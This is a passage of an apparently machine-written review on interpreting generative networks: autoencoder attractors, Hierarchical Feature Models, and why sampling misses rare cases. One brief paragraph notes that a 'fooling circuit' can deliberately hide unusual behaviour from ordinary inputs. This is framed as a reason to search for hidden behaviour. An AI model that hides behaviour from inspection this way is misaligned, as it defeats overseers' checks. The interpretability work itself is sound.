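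The method also works on somewhat larger models. Other researchers had identified 26 components that help GPT-2 small, an early language model, predict which name comes next in a sentence. Huang and colleagues' interpretation differed from theirs for only three of these components. The largest model Huang and colleagues studied had 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

The results depend on D and the threshold ε. Huang and colleagues varied ε until the matching inputs showed a coherent pattern, which could favor tidy explanations. In the letter-counting example, a looser threshold would eventually admit strings with four g's even after the extra processing step. Reporting how the set of inputs changes over a range of thresholds would be more informative.

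### Attractors as a probe that needs no data

Stereotyped outputs can still be useful evidence if they come from a known procedure. Fumero and colleagues used attractors to examine the autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion without giving it any images. They drew 4,096 random hidden states, one for each dimension of the hidden layer, and repeatedly decoded and encoded them until the states settled.

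They then approximated the hidden states of real images by combining attractors. An algorithm added one attractor at a time, each time the one that most reduced the remaining error. They tested this on 500 images from each of six collections, including satellite and medical images. In all six, the attractors gave a lower error than the same number of random directions.

As a set, the attractors capture some of the structure of real images, although each one decodes to a texture or pattern that, viewed alone, might suggest the autoencoder had learned little. But random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because they contain nothing learned. Comparing the attractors with building blocks computed from a small set of real photographs would show how much the probe recovers.

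A simple inequality shows why attractors don't limit what an autoencoder can reproduce. If a is the attractor nearest to the hidden state of image x, then

‖x − decode(encode(x))‖ ≤ ‖x − decode(a)‖ + L·‖encode(x) − a‖

where L is the most by which the decoder can stretch distances. Fumero and colleagues use a squared version of this bound. The first term on the right is small if the attractor is a good prototype for x, and the second is small if the attractors cover the hidden layer well. When both are small, the autoencoder must reproduce x accurately. But it may also reproduce x accurately when both are large, so a poor set of prototypes doesn't imply poor reconstruction.

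The path to an attractor can also contain information that the endpoint lacks. As one digit autoencoder trained, noise and real digits led to increasingly similar attractors, but their paths became easier to tell apart. Fumero and colleagues used such paths to detect unfamiliar images with a large network trained on ImageNet. When they set the detector to accept 95% of familiar images, it wrongly accepted 26% to 30% of images from four other collections. A method based on distances to training images wrongly accepted 34.5% to 100%, but it was a weak baseline because it did worse than chance overall on two of the four collections.

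### Networks with a known deep distribution

Interpretation is easier if the designer chooses the distribution over hidden states, p(s), in advance. Marsili and Roudi proposed fixing this distribution at a chosen resolution and training only the output layer. Xie and Marsili built such a network with the Hierarchical Feature Model, whose features range from broad to fine.

Sampling from this distribution needs no Gibbs chain. The sampler picks the finest active feature according to its known probability, switches off all finer ones, and flips a fair coin for each broader one. The resulting states follow p(s) exactly, so a stuck chain can't cause stereotyped outputs. The sampler can still draw states in different proportions from those the training data produce. Both sets of proportions are easy to calculate, so a researcher can check this directly.

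The features can also be easier to interpret than those of an RBM. Xie and Marsili made 6,000 artificial images by combining four known patterns, and the network recovered all four. Any further features were weak and noisy. They also trained a separate network on each country's answers to a 50-question personality questionnaire. In six of the eight countries they show, the first five features matched the five personality traits the questionnaire is supposed to measure. In a network trained on digits, the broad features held most of the information about which digit an image showed.

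Adding features one at a time barely changed the broad features already learned, whereas doing so in an RBM disturbed them. But when Xie and Marsili trained 100 features together, several were nearly duplicates. Two states that differ only in which duplicate is active would give similar images, so a known distribution over many states doesn't guarantee varied outputs.

These networks have one hidden layer, and their decoder samples each pixel independently. Because p(s) is the same for any data, it shows how the features are organized but not what they represent.

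### Why typical samples reveal little about rare cases

Even a perfect generator seldom produces rare cases. In Song and colleagues' set of letters, 74 of the 44,800 training images were q's. A generator with exactly the right frequencies would produce no q in about one of every five batches of 1,000 samples. If a kind of output never appears in n independent samples, its probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 60,000 samples, that is one in 20,000.

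A generator that favors common states makes this much worse. In *A random energy approach to deep learning*, the frequency of a state in the data is proportional to its frequency in generated samples raised to a power b. The letter n occurs 61 times as often as q in the training set. If each letter had a single state and b were 0.5, the generator would produce about 3,700 n's for every q. Someone looking at its samples could conclude that the layer had never learned q.

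The RBM that Xie and Marsili trained on digits is a more extreme case. Encoding a single letter and decoding the result shows that its decoder can also draw letters, which no feasible number of samples would reveal.

Rare inputs can also expose errors that typical ones do not. One network that Huang and colleagues studied added pairs of three-digit numbers with 98% accuracy. They found that all its mistakes came from failing to carry reliably from the ones to the hundreds. The ones digits affect the hundreds digit only if the two tens digits add up to 9, as in 352 + 249. This happens in a tenth of problems with random digits, so most sampled problems would not reveal the fault.

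The fooling circuit shows that someone can also hide unusual behavior deliberately. The circuit barely changes how the network responds to ordinary photographs, so even a large and varied set of them would not reveal what the altered units do with other inputs.

*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods for interpreting networks should give an upper limit on how much the details they discard can affect behavior. It distinguishes between details that the network fails to resolve and details that the researcher's tool leaves out. A sample may look stereotyped because the layer merged two kinds of image, or because an averaging decoder blurred a difference that the layer still represents. Later layers can use the difference only in the second case.

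Their paper is a research agenda and does not yet provide such limits for large networks. One can already test directly for a known rare case. To find out whether a layer represents q's, one can encode real q's that were not in the training set, check whether the layer's states for them differ from its states for similar letters such as g, and decode those states. To find unknown rare cases, one has to search deliberately for unusual inputs or states, because drawing more typical samples mostly produces the same kinds of output.
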